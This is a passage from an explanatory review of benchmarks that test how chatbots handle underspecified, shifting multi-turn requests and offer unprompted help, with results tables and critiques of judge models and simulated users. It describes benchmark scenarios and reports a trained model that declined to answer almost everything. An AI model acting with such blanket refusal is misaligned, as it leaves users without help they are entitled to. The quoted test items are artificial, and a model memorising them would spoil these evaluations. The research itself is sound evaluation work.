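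In an invented conversation about the snowballs, the user first asks how many Jay will have after two hours if he makes 25 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. She then corrects the rate to 20 an hour. Finally, she asks how long he needs to reach 60. The goal and all the facts now match the original problem, so the answer is still 5 hours. A chatbot that kept using 25 would get about three and a half hours.

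A language model generates the false starts and the earlier tasks, and a second check removes any that would change the final answer. In the main experiment, the user makes two of each kind of change (a new detail, a correction, a switch of goal) over up to seven turns. The table shows scores for five of the nine models, first on the original problem and then in conversation.

| Model | Maths | Databases | Research questions | Software repair |
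|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5% | 80 → 71% | 65 → 57% | 86 → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0% | 75 → 72% | 51 → 40% | 86 → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5% | 75 → 68% | 55 → 52% | 86 → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5% | 76 → 53% | 36 → 15% | 76 → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0% | 72 → 66% | 49 → 34% | 72 → 0% |

The software test has only 50 problems, so Gemini's two-point drop is a single problem. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero, which Tack and colleagues link to agents using up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files. Those zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood what the user wanted. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were given 200 calls per turn because they hit the limit more readily.

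On maths, most of GPT 5.5's loss comes from switching goals. The model scored 96% when the user only added details and 97% when she only made corrections, but 87.5% when she only switched goals. The number of turns seems to matter much less. GPT 5.1 scored 87% in a four-turn conversation with three changes and 87.5% when Tack and colleagues stretched it to seven turns by repeating messages. With six changes in seven turns, it scored 82%.

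They also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two added details, but only 82% of the time in conversations with two switches, so part of the problem is that the model loses track of the goal. On database problems with switches, stating the full current goal at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below its 80% on the original problems.

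Only the last answer counts in this test, so a chatbot that failed the user's first task and got the second one right would receive full marks.

### Misunderstanding or unreliability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation from Laban and colleagues. They consider an early guess a rational response to incomplete information, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and discourage evasive replies. In their account, the failure comes when the user adds a fragment and the chatbot takes it as approval of its last answer. They express this by separating two steps:

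*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) · *P*(*I* | *C*),

where *C* is the conversation so far, *I* is what the user might want, *R* is the reply, and the sum runs over the possible values of *I*. The first factor is the ability to carry out a clear request, and the second is the ability to work out what the request is. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second gets worse.

One proposed remedy is a second language model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes only that to the chatbot. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and successful full requests. One rule is to assume that users are dissatisfied with an answer unless they have explicitly approved it. Rewriting raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% on full requests.

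Forgetting doesn't appear to be the main problem. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%, whereas rewriting raised it to 73.9%. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) similarly found that models working on research plans broke a brief's rules when the user kept asking for improvements, even when they could restate those rules almost perfectly. The measured rate of violations depended heavily on which model did the judging.

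Necessary information is missing from the conversation in the early turns, but by the final turn the user has revealed every piece. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that larger models cannot solve the problem because the information is missing. They also cite a loss of roughly 60% across all models as evidence of a structural limit, but 60% is about the share of the score that models keep, so the loss is about 40%.

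The success of rewriting doesn't settle the dispute, because the mediator removes the chatbot's old answers as well as clarifying the request, so Laban and colleagues' account also predicts an improvement. When they restated the request at the end but left the old answers in place, GPT-4o-mini reached only 66.5%. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the order of the pieces, but the gap between their results is what one would expect if old answers do some of the harm. Both explanations could be right, since a chatbot that wrongly treats the user's silence as approval may keep building on its last answer.

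Developers can also try to train the habit away. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and for declining to answer when some of the pieces had been deliberately withheld. Training began with complete problems and moved on to increasingly long conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on split requests rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its score when all the pieces came in one message. On maths, its accuracy in split conversations rose from 72.8% to 82.2%.

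When information was missing, the trained model declined to answer 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Li and colleagues got good results from a smaller model when a tenth of the training conversations rewarded declining. But when half of them did, the model declined to answer almost everything and its ratio fell to 27.4%. The reward requires only that the model decline, so it doesn't teach the model to ask for the missing information.

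### Rejected suggestions and newer models

The most recent study, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks at suggestions that the user makes and then withdraws. It adapts 414 of the problems that Laban and colleagues had split. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound and spends $300. Partway through, the user suggests changing the number of bags to two. The right answer becomes $150 if the user confirms the change and stays at $300 if the user drops the idea. In another version, the user proposes no change and just asks two questions about the number of bags.

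Across eight models, the average score was 91.7% for the full request and 55.4% for the split one. The two harmless questions lowered the split score further, to 51.0%. It was 49.9% when the user accepted the suggested change and 47.4% when she rejected it, so the largest drop came from a suggestion that should have had no effect. Even within a single message, rejected suggestions lowered the average from 91.7% to 84.2%.

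In one case, GPT-5.6-Luna calculated someone's earnings using a pay rate that the user had just rejected. Among problems that models solved in the plain split conversation but failed after a rejection, Chen and colleagues found the rejected detail in 60% of the wrong replies. Their check counts any mention of the detail, even in an explanation, so it may not have caused every error.

The four newest models in the study did well on code and badly on most other tasks. The table gives their scores on the full request and then on the split one, without any suggested changes.

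| Model | Code | Maths | Databases | Software commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96 → 93% | 95 → 77% | 94 → 43% | 87 → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88% | 95 → 65% | 94 → 42% | 95 → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99% | 97 → 73% | 99 → 42% | 98 → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95% | 98 → 56% | 93 → 36% | 94 → 38% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Also, five of the eight models, including two much smaller ones, had database scores between 42% and 43%, so something about the problems or the scoring may be limiting how well any model can do.

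The maths results look much worse than those of Tack and colleagues, who found that revealing details gradually lowered GPT 5.5's score by only three points on problems from the same collection. But Tack and colleagues added details only twice and used templates that kept every number intact. Chen and colleagues split each problem as finely as possible and told the simulated user to be lazy and brief. They also scored only the final reply and capped its length, counting any hidden reasoning towards the cap. The drop in score from splitting a request therefore depends a great deal on the test's design, as well as on the model.

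Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. The model in training sees only the messy conversation and learns to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that sees the complete, current request. This raised the average score of four smaller models from 40.3% to 51.1%, but Qwen3-8B's maths score after a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

### The user eventually says everything

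The main limit of all these split-request tests is that the user supplies everything the chatbot needs before the conversation ends. If an evaluator split up the packing request from earlier, the woman would mention her cat by the fourth or fifth message even if the chatbot never asked about pets, though a good question might bring the cat up sooner. A chatbot that told her to go on each time and then wrote an excellent list would get full marks without having found out anything for itself. The customs rule could not appear in the test at all, because the pieces come from a request written by someone who already knew what to ask for.

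Real users leave more out. In an experiment cited by Laban and colleagues, Chang, Anderson and Hofman hired people to put fully specified problems to a chatbot in their own words, and these people passed on all the information only 34% of the time. For this and other reasons, Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate how often chatbots go wrong in ordinary use. To test whether a chatbot would have asked about the cat, an evaluator needs a simulated user that reacts freely and can avoid mentioning the cat until the chatbot asks.

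## Testing whether the chatbot finds out what a simulated user has not said

A simulated user can keep quiet about the cat for as long as the evaluator wants. The evaluator writes a hidden goal and a persona (who the user is and how she talks), gives both to a language model, and lets that model answer whatever the chatbot says. For the woman moving abroad, the file might contain:

- an opening message, in which she says she is moving abroad and wants a packing list
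- facts she knows but hasn't mentioned: she has a cat, she has hired a van, and the new flat has no furniture
- rules for revealing them, for example that she brings up the cat only if the chatbot asks about pets or about who is travelling with her
- a stopping point, such as eight turns or the first list she would be happy to use
- a scoring rule, which might check that the final list includes a carrier for the cat, and record whether the chatbot learned about the cat by asking

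The rules for when the simulated user reveals facts are the hardest part to get right. If she mentions the cat too readily, the chatbot gets the information without doing anything, as in the split-request tests. If she mentions it only when the chatbot uses the word "pets", a good score is mostly luck. No rule can make her reveal the customs inventory, because she has never heard of it. Checking whether the chatbot raises it requires a test of unasked help, which the next section covers.

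### A database as the answer key

Customer service was a convenient place to start, because a company's records show whether the customer got what she wanted. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a simulated customer with private instructions talk to a chatbot that could look up and change records and had to follow the company's policies. To succeed, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the chatbot must leave the database identical to the one correct version and include in its messages any information the instructions call for, which a program checks by searching for the exact text. *τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

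A polite chatbot still fails this check if the result is wrong. For example, it fails if the customer wanted the refund on her credit card and it put the money on a gift card without asking, because the record is then wrong. But the check doesn't count how many questions the chatbot asked, and it works only for tasks with a single right outcome, so it can't be used for a task like writing a packing list.

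Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^*k*, the chance that a chatbot succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at a task. A chatbot that succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

In June 2025 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ²-bench, which added 114 telecom tasks in which the user can also operate tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), as a customer does when a technician talks her through a repair. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice conversations and tasks that require searching a company's internal documents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had real people play the customer in the original 165 tasks, which provides evidence on how closely simulated users resemble people.

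### A spreadsheet that becomes an enterprise system

Open-ended conversations have no database to compare, so the evaluator has to write the answer key into the scenario. Chen and colleagues do this in their TurnFlow test. Each scenario is a file with a persona, an opening message, the facts and constraints the user can reveal, and an ordered list of aims that determines what the user brings up and when. The file also lists what the chatbot's last reply must contain and avoid. A language model wrote the scenarios from topics in real chatbot conversations, and automatic checks rejected any that revealed the ending too early.

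In one scenario, a beginner wants help with an inventory tracker in Excel. Over the next few turns, the user asks for barcode scanning, a connection to the Square payment system, live updates across several locations, supplier automation and demand forecasting. Each request sounds like a natural next step. In the last message, the user asks for a timeline for building all of this within a couple of months. By then the tracker has become an enterprise software project, and a good chatbot would say so and reject the timeline.

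The simulated user prepares each message in three steps:

1. A language model reads the chatbot's reply and notes what it did, what it asked, what information is missing and whether it broke a constraint.
2. Fixed rules choose the user's reaction in order of priority. She may correct the chatbot, supply a fact, point out a contradiction, add a constraint or move on.
3. A language model puts the chosen reaction into her words.

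Chen and colleagues separated these steps because a language model that saw the whole file and chose freely what to say tended to spoil the test. They checked 40 scenarios by hand to see whether the conversation reached the intended final request with every key fact disclosed and nothing given away. It did so in 35 cases with the three-step method, in 14 when they fixed each of the user's actions beforehand, and in only 3 when the model decided what to reveal. In one of the failures, the user needed a children's camp that cost under 500 yuan and didn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. The simulated user moved the lesson and raised the budget, which removed the conflict the chatbot was supposed to notice. When a simulated user is built from a single prompt, it is worth reading a good number of transcripts before trusting the scores.

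Scoring also combines a model with rules. A language model reads the final reply and extracts evidence, such as whether the reply treats the expanded tracker as feasible. Ordinary code then compares that evidence with the scenario's required and forbidden elements and decides whether the reply passes. In the published example, the chatbot failed because it recognised how complicated the project had become but still supplied a plan measured in months. A judge model awarding marks out of ten might well have given that reply a high score.

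In the spreadsheet scenario, as with the two-day gap in the packing example, everything the chatbot needs is already in the conversation. TurnFlow therefore mostly tests whether the chatbot notices the facts, since the aims bring them out whether or not it asks.

Nine chatbots attempted the 490 scenarios. Pass rates ran from 42.86% for Qwen3.6-27B to 59.59% for Kimi K3, and varied far more between categories than between chatbots:

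| What the chatbot has to do | Scenarios | Average pass rate | Best chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of which requirements still apply | 100 | 92% | GPT-5.5, 96% |
| Satisfy several constraints at once | 100 | 57% | Claude Opus 4.6, 79% |
| Put a hard rule ahead of a preference | 97 | 57% | GPT-5.5, 73% |
| Reopen an unresolved decision before helping to carry it out | 114 | 25% | Kimi K3, 54% |
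| Notice that a project has outgrown the user's means | 79 | 25% | Kimi K3, 44% |

GPT-5.5 passed only 12% of the scenarios about unresolved decisions. In one of them, from an earlier round of testing, a new graduate asks whether it is realistic to find eight freelance clients within three months, and GPT-5.5 questions the sums. Later the graduate announces a first sales visit that week and asks if there is anything else to think about. GPT-5.5 fails because it helps with the pitch without going back to the sums.

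That standard is defensible, particularly as the graduate asked. But a chatbot that follows Anthropic's guidance on autonomy might object once and then help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the conversational policies they used as criteria, so some of these failures may reflect a disagreement about how often to repeat a warning. The number of turns doesn't seem to cause these failures. When Chen and colleagues put all the user's information into one message, chatbots recovered from 81% of sampled failures to track requirements, but from only 1 of 64 failures to reopen a decision.

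Three annotators reviewed 100 scenarios. By majority vote, they found the hidden facts and the order of disclosure plausible in 90%, the final challenge consistent with the conversation before it in 93%, and the scoring criteria valid in 89%. In 87%, all three held. If the full set is similar, about 64 of the 490 scenarios have some flaw, which is more than the four scenarios by which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.6.

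Chen and colleagues also tested whether using a live user was worth the extra effort. They used their original scenarios, some of which they have since replaced. Chatbots passed 36.5% of the same 200 cases with the live user, 35.0% with saved user messages, and 32.5% when they wrote only the last reply to a saved history. They passed 43.5% when fixed templates stated each fact on schedule, probably because a template never omits a fact or words it obscurely.

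Borrowed histories often changed individual verdicts, even though the averages are fairly close. When a chatbot that had failed a scenario was given the history of one that had passed, its verdict changed to a pass 62.5% of the time. In the reverse case, passes became failures 60.4% of the time. Reusing a chatbot's own earlier history never changed the verdict.

Swapping the language model inside the simulated user mattered much less. On 100 scenarios, neither of two replacements changed any chatbot's pass rate by more than four points or changed the ranking of the four chatbots tested. But the rules for choosing reactions stayed the same, so these results are little evidence of how chatbots would do with a differently designed user.

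### What unlocks a hidden fact

Other researchers make the chatbot work for the information. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, built a simulated traveller who reveals preferences only as hints. Someone who wants a direct flight, for instance, talks about a packed schedule and keeping transit time short. The traveller's reaction depends on what the chatbot says:

- A specific question about something the traveller cares about earns a hint.
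- A specific question about anything else gets the answer that the traveller has no preference.
- A general question, such as whether the traveller has any preferences for the car, gets a request to be more specific.
- Any other message gets a neutral reply that reveals nothing.

The simulated traveller volunteers a randomly chosen preference after three consecutive turns without a successful question. Because of the rule against general questions, a chatbot does better by asking about a list of specifics, such as seats, stopovers and bed sizes. Real people often answer general questions, so the rule penalises what may be the most sensible way to begin.

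*VibeSearchBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and UniPat AI, has 200 search tasks in which the user reveals needs in stages, each only after a set condition is met. In one task, the user asks for good new games to buy. Once the chatbot suggests some, the user adds that they must date from 2025, then gives further requirements as the list gets shorter. Two of the task's ten stages depend on the chatbot asking the right question. The user wants developers with their own art departments, but mentions this only if the chatbot asks about production teams or how the art is made. The user also wants those departments to have recognition from a particular awards ceremony, and says so only if asked about awards.

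The hidden persona is a graphic designer who reviews game art, which explains both requirements. Nothing in the opening message hints at this. Because the stages come in strict order, a chatbot that never asks about art teams doesn't learn the remaining requirements either. Across all the tasks, hardly any conversations reached the end of the user's list.

*InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) starts each conversation with a one-sentence message that could come from either of two quite different people. In one case, the user asks to connect with others who understand what they are going through, and a hidden description says they are an international student with a tight budget, a busy timetable and a language barrier. The user reveals at most one fact per message, so a chatbot gains nothing by asking four questions at once, although many real people would answer all four.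 The simulated user can also see which items on the scoring checklist are still open and starts giving hints after two unproductive turns, which helps chatbots that never ask questions.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) presents 2,620 underspecified problems for chatbots that can call outside services. In one problem, the user has heard about a big game coming up and wants to know when it is. The user withholds four details (the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October) and works them into replies when the chatbot asks for clarification. After the chatbot answers, the user makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation.

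### What counts as success

All of these tests reward some kind of understanding of the user, but their scores measure different things:

| Test | What counts as success | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| TurnFlow | The last reply satisfies the scenario's rules on required and forbidden elements | Kimi K3, 59.6% of scenarios |
| UserBench | For each part of the trip, the chatbot picks an option that meets every preference (0.8 points) or the cheapest such option (1 point) | GPT-4o, average 0.33 |
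| InfoQuest | A judge model answers yes to five questions about how well the chatbot dealt with the user's situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.39 out of 5 |
| VibeSearchBench | The facts the chatbot collects match a reference set | Claude Opus 4.6, 30.3 out of 100 |
| ToolTurns | A judge model finds that the chatbot fully met the request | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.6% of requests |

The UserBench and InfoQuest results date from 2025 and are mainly useful for what they show about the scoring. UserBench's main version counts only the first option the chatbot picks for each part of the trip, while another version lets it submit several and counts the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 when it could submit several options, even though the share of the traveller's preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%.

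Three of the 18 options for each part of a trip are correct, so even a chatbot allowed only one choice would be right 17% of the time by picking at random. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B did about that well. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences (34%) but scored slightly below GPT-4o, so learning more about the user didn't guarantee a better choice.

VibeSearchBench has a judge model compare the chatbot's facts with a reference set that averages 298 per task. Precision *P* is the share of the chatbot's facts that help to cover the reference set, and recall *R* is the share of the reference set that they cover. The score for each task is

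*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 27% precision and 37% recall. A chatbot can score low because it never asked about art departments, but also because it searched badly, ran out of working memory or padded its answer. To measure how well it uncovers unstated needs, an evaluator would have to check separately which stages it unlocked.

ToolTurns has almost the opposite problem. Its judge model is given the request, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool results, but apparently not the withheld details. If the user meant the Lakers, and the chatbot asked nothing and correctly gave the date of a big football match, the judge's input would not reveal the mistake.

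Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations, and all nine chatbots did better on the first request than on either follow-up. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request, 65.4% on the second and 68.6% on the third, while GPT-4o-mini scored 65.2%, 55.7% and 50.3%. Part of the drop may come from the judge, which sees only the tool results for the current request and so may mistake facts the chatbot looked up earlier for made-up ones. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this affects the scores.

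They also graded each conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on this rubric but second to last on success, meeting 56.3% of requests. Across the nine chatbots, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer tool calls than any other chatbot, and the rubric gives credit for efficiency whether or not the user gets an answer.

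### The price of a question

None of the success measures in the table lowers the chatbot's score for asking questions. De Oliveira and colleagues note that too many questions frustrate people, and they report the number of turns alongside the score. Qian and colleagues rarely saw chatbots ask too many questions and found early guessing far more common. Excessive questioning could become more common if developers start training chatbots on tests that don't penalize it.

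In an invented version of the packing test, the list depends on five hidden facts, and the evaluator uses the formula

score = *w* · *D* + (1 − *w*) · *R* − *c* · *Q*.

*D* is the percentage of hidden facts the user revealed, *R* is the final list's mark out of 100, *Q* is the number of questions, *w* is the weight on discovery, and *c* is the penalty per question. Suppose one chatbot asks 12 questions, learns all five facts and writes a list that scores 95. Another asks two well-chosen questions, learns three facts and writes a list that scores 90. A third asks nothing and writes a long list that covers pets, bicycles and furniture just in case, which scores 70.

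| Weighting | 12 questions | 2 questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half for discovery, questions free | **97.5** | 75 | 35 |
| Result only, 15 points per question | −85 | 60 | **70** |
| Result only, 3 points per question | 59 | **84** | 70 |

Scoring rewards chatbots for interrogating the user if half the marks are for discovery, or for guessing if each question loses 15 points. Giving no marks for discovery doesn't solve the problem on its own, because a chatbot that interrogates the user still wins by 95 to 90 when there is no penalty for questions.

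The two good questions together improve the list by 20 points, so they are worth asking if the evaluator deducts less than 10 points per question. The other ten improve it by 5 points in total, so they are worth asking only if the deduction is less than half a point per question. The right deduction depends on users, and the evaluator has to learn it from them, for instance by finding out how much worse a list people would accept to avoid another question.

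There is also a case for reporting discovery alongside the score instead of including it. The third chatbot gets no credit for discovery, even though its list has a section on pets, which helps the cat. A chatbot that learns about the cat gets full credit even if it then forgets. *D* is useful for explaining a bad result because it shows whether the chatbot failed to find something out or failed to use it.

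Qian and colleagues suggest several rewards for training, including a bonus for each preference uncovered, a reward that shrinks with every turn, and a penalty for correct answers given after too little conversation. The penalty seems like a mistake, because a chatbot would incur it for working out from a passing mention of the vet that the woman has a pet.

### When a stated assumption beats a question

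A chatbot can also guess, say that it is guessing, and invite a correction. In the earlier case of the van and the two suitcases, asking first earned 9 points.

Suppose the chatbot writes the van list instead and says at the top that it has assumed a van. Half the time the assumption is right and the chatbot scores 10. Otherwise she corrects it and gets the suitcase list a turn later. The chatbot then loses one point for the extra turn and half a point for making her read a list she can't use, so it scores 8.5. The average is 9.25, slightly better than asking.

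This depends on her noticing the assumption. If she misses it and packs from the wrong list, she ends up with 2. Asking is better once she misses more than about one wrong assumption in 13. She may notice an assumption often enough if it is in the first line of the reply, but probably not if it is at the bottom of a long list.

Stated assumptions work best when one guess is much likelier than the others and a wrong guess is easy to correct. They also suit preferences that the user forms only on seeing something, such as the order of the packing list. *VibeSearchBench* argues for mixing partial results with questions, rather than clarifying everything first, for the same reason. A question is better before a step that is hard to undo, like cancelling a flight. Another reason for caution is that chatbots in the split-request experiments often kept a wrong answer they had committed to, even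 after a correction.

Simulated users don't always correct a chatbot that states a wrong assumption. In UserBench, a message that states an assumption without asking a question would probably get a neutral reply that reveals no preference. In ToolTurns, an answer closes the request and the user moves on to a follow-up, so a chatbot that assumed the wrong sport may never find out. TurnFlow's user can correct the chatbot. An evaluator could add a similar rule to any of these tests, requiring the user to point out in her next message any stated assumption that conflicts with the hidden file.

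## Measuring useful help that nobody asked for

To reward a chatbot for raising the customs rule or the two-day gap unprompted, an evaluator has to decide which additions would be useful. A chatbot could add any number of things, so an evaluator who decides only after reading the reply can find a reason to reward almost anything.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the criterion before the chatbot replies. In one example, the user has spent several turns preparing an installation for an event. She then says that the paperwork is final and that she will load the hatchback after work the next day. One reply compliments the plan and wishes her a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord go in last and come out first. She didn't ask for loading advice, but her mention of the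 hatchback makes it useful.

Harfi and colleagues give credit here only for help with a need that the conversation implies but the user hasn't stated. They give no credit for doing the requested task well, asking about something the user has already explained, or making a general offer of more help.

### A rubric written before the reply

Each conversation involves a planner, a simulated user and a chatbot, all of them language models, and a judge model grades the result. Harfi and colleagues restrict what each one sees:

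| Role | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's persona, the hidden goal, a plan for the conversation and everything said so far, but not the user's way of talking | Decides what the user mentions next and which replies count, and writes the rubric |
| Simulated user | The persona, a way of talking (such as terse and precise) and the planner's instruction | Writes the user's message |
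| Chatbot | The conversation only | Replies |
| Judge model | The conversation, the rubric and the reply | Grades the reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail |

In the hatchback example, the planner has the user mention loading the car and selects the next reply for grading. Before that reply is generated, the planner writes a rubric describing what would earn each grade, using only details the user has already disclosed. The rubric states a principle (here, that the car justifies some advice about packing) but doesn't prescribe the form of the reply. The judge must quote the words that support its grade.

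The planner isn't told how the user talks, because it might otherwise write rubrics that favour a matching tone. It also has to limit each message to at most one important new detail. If the user disclosed everything at once, the test would mostly measure reading comprehension. The limit also lets the evaluator know exactly which clues the chatbot had at each point.

Harfi and colleagues score replies at three stages of the conversation, which they call emergent, critical and recovery:

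| Stage | Usual turns | What earns a pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clue | 1–3 | Inferring a need from a single detail | A user asks what goes into a design review package and mentions that the coordinator is away. The chatbot warns that the schedule may need some slack. |
| Several clues | 4–7 | Combining details into a new conclusion | A user planning a two-night trip mentions some ripe tomatoes. The chatbot points out that they won't last until she gets back. |
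| After sign-off | 8–10 | Adding something useful and specific once the user has said the task is finished | The chatbot suggests how to load the hatchback. |

The two days without storage in the packing example would fit the several-clues stage, since the chatbot has to combine two dates. The customs inventory fits less well, because a language model writes the rubrics and would include the inventory only if it had learned the rule and applied it.

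### What chatbots do after the user signs off

The test has 198 conversations with 624 scored moments: 201 with one clue, 232 with several and 191 after sign-off. Harfi and colleagues ran each conversation once with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the chatbot. The 16 models they compared then wrote new replies only at the scored moments, which makes ProactBench a fixed-history test. These are the pass rates for eight of the models:

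| Model | One clue | Several clues | After sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 25.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

The rubrics for sign-off are meant to be the most lenient of the three, yet 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of them. Long conversations don't seem to be the cause, because for 15 of the models, Harfi and colleagues found no clear sign that scores fell when the relevant detail was further back in the conversation.

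Most failures come from treating the conversation as over. Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 failed replies from eight models to a user's sign-off. In 44% the chatbot wrote a generic closing, such as wishing the user a good trip, and in 45% it repeated work it had already delivered. Another 6% were curt acknowledgements, and 4% were suggestions unrelated to anything the user had mentioned. Generic closings made up 70% of GPT-4o's failures, and repetition made up 69% of GPT-5.5's.

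Scores after sign-off also correlate less with general ability than scores at the other two stages. Harfi and colleagues compared all three with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.83 on average. The one-clue and several-clues scores correlate with them about as strongly (0.80 and 0.86), but the sign-off score's average correlation is only 0.51. For example, Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench by 89.6% to 85.0% but passes a fifth as many sign-offs.

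A correlation of 0.51 is far from zero, and with only 16 models the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.7. Most of the sign-off scores are also bunched near the bottom, where chance affects the order more. The result still suggests that an evaluator can't predict this behaviour from a model's exam results.

### How far to trust the grades

The 198 conversations come from only 25 situations. Harfi and colleagues planned a conversation for each situation in ten different ways of talking, then discarded the plans that failed their checks. They calculated the 95% range for GPT-5.5's sign-off score, 30.4% to 44.0%, as if every scored moment were independent. Since several of those moments are variants of the same situation, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

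To check the judge model, Harfi and colleagues had people grade 60 replies with the same rubrics. Of the 45 replies that at least three people graded, the judge matched the majority exactly on 29 (64.4%) and was within one grade on 42. On the other three, people passed a reply that the judge had failed.

When people and the judge disagreed, people were more lenient on 11 replies and harsher on five. Harfi and colleagues see no systematic bias in this. The split could have arisen by chance, but the judge may still be somewhat strict. Agreement was highest after sign-off, at 72%. The researchers also excluded one rater for agreeing too little with the judge. This rule slightly favours the judge, but they had set it in advance and it barely changed the results.

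This exercise tests whether the judge applies the rubric as people would. The raters had to accept the planner's view of what the user needed, so their grades can't show that the planner was right.

Another problem is that GPT-5.4 served as both planner and judge, and the top model came from the same company. Harfi and colleagues therefore had two other models regrade the replies of seven chatbots in 50 of the conversations. The table shows GPT-5.5's lead over the runner-up after sign-off, counting a partial pass as half a pass.

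| Judge | GPT-5.5's score | Lead over second place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9% | 25.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7% | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 5.0 points |

GPT-5.5 stays in first place, but most of its lead depends on the judge. With all three stages combined, both of the other judges put Qwen3.5-397B first. Those judges still used rubrics written by GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 tends to generate the same useful additions as GPT-5.5, changing the judge wouldn't remove GPT-5.5's advantage.

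The borrowed conversation history also affects the results. Harfi and colleagues recreated 20 of the conversations with GPT-5.5 in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro and retested 11 models on them. The overall rankings were similar to the originals (correlation 0.80), but the sign-off rankings matched less closely (0.59), with the small model Qwen3.5-9B falling from first to fourth.

Finally, the users and their needs are synthetic. All the personas are English-speaking Americans, and Harfi and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes to unsolicited advice differ between cultures.

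### Whether people want the extra help

Harfi and colleagues argue that people want the kind of help ProactBench rewards. As evidence, they cite a separate experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new replies to the sign-offs with the rubric for that moment in its instructions. Eight raters then read conversations with the original and new replies side by side, without knowing which was which. They preferred the rubric-guided reply in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting two ties.

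The preference held even where the original reply had already passed (70%). One rater, who spent a median of 20 seconds on each comparison, mostly chose the original replies. Without that rater, the figure rises to 89.5%.

The experiment shows that readers tend to prefer a specific suggestion to the usual sign-off, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro can write such suggestions when told what to aim for. Its low score therefore reflects its default behavior at least as much as a lack of ability. But the rubric it was given described what kind of suggestion would pass, so the experiment can't show how often it would have found a worthwhile suggestion on its own.

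The wording of the question also favoured the new replies. Raters chose which reply was "more helpful and proactive", and the rubric had instructed the model to be proactive. A rater who found a suggestion useful but slightly annoying would still have had to choose the reply containing it.

Even with a neutral question, raters reading someone else's conversation couldn't tell whether the user welcomed the help. They don't know whether she has loaded that car a dozen times and has her own system. They were paid to read both replies carefully, whereas she has just said she is finished and may be about to leave. They also judge each suggestion only once, while an ordinary user would get one at the end of every conversation. Nobody can ask this user what she thought, because a language model invented her.

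Observing people in their own conversations would give better evidence. A developer could add a suggestion to a random half of those conversations and record whether people act on it, ignore it or eventually turn suggestions off.

### Needs from earlier sessions

ProactBench's chatbot knows nothing about the user at the start. *π-Bench* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and nine universities, tests assistants that have worked with the same simulated person before and can still open the files from those sessions. It has five users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, each with 20 tasks. The tasks contain 524 hidden intentions, such as wanting to keep a file-naming convention from an earlier session.

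During each task, the simulated user puts every hidden intention into one of three categories:

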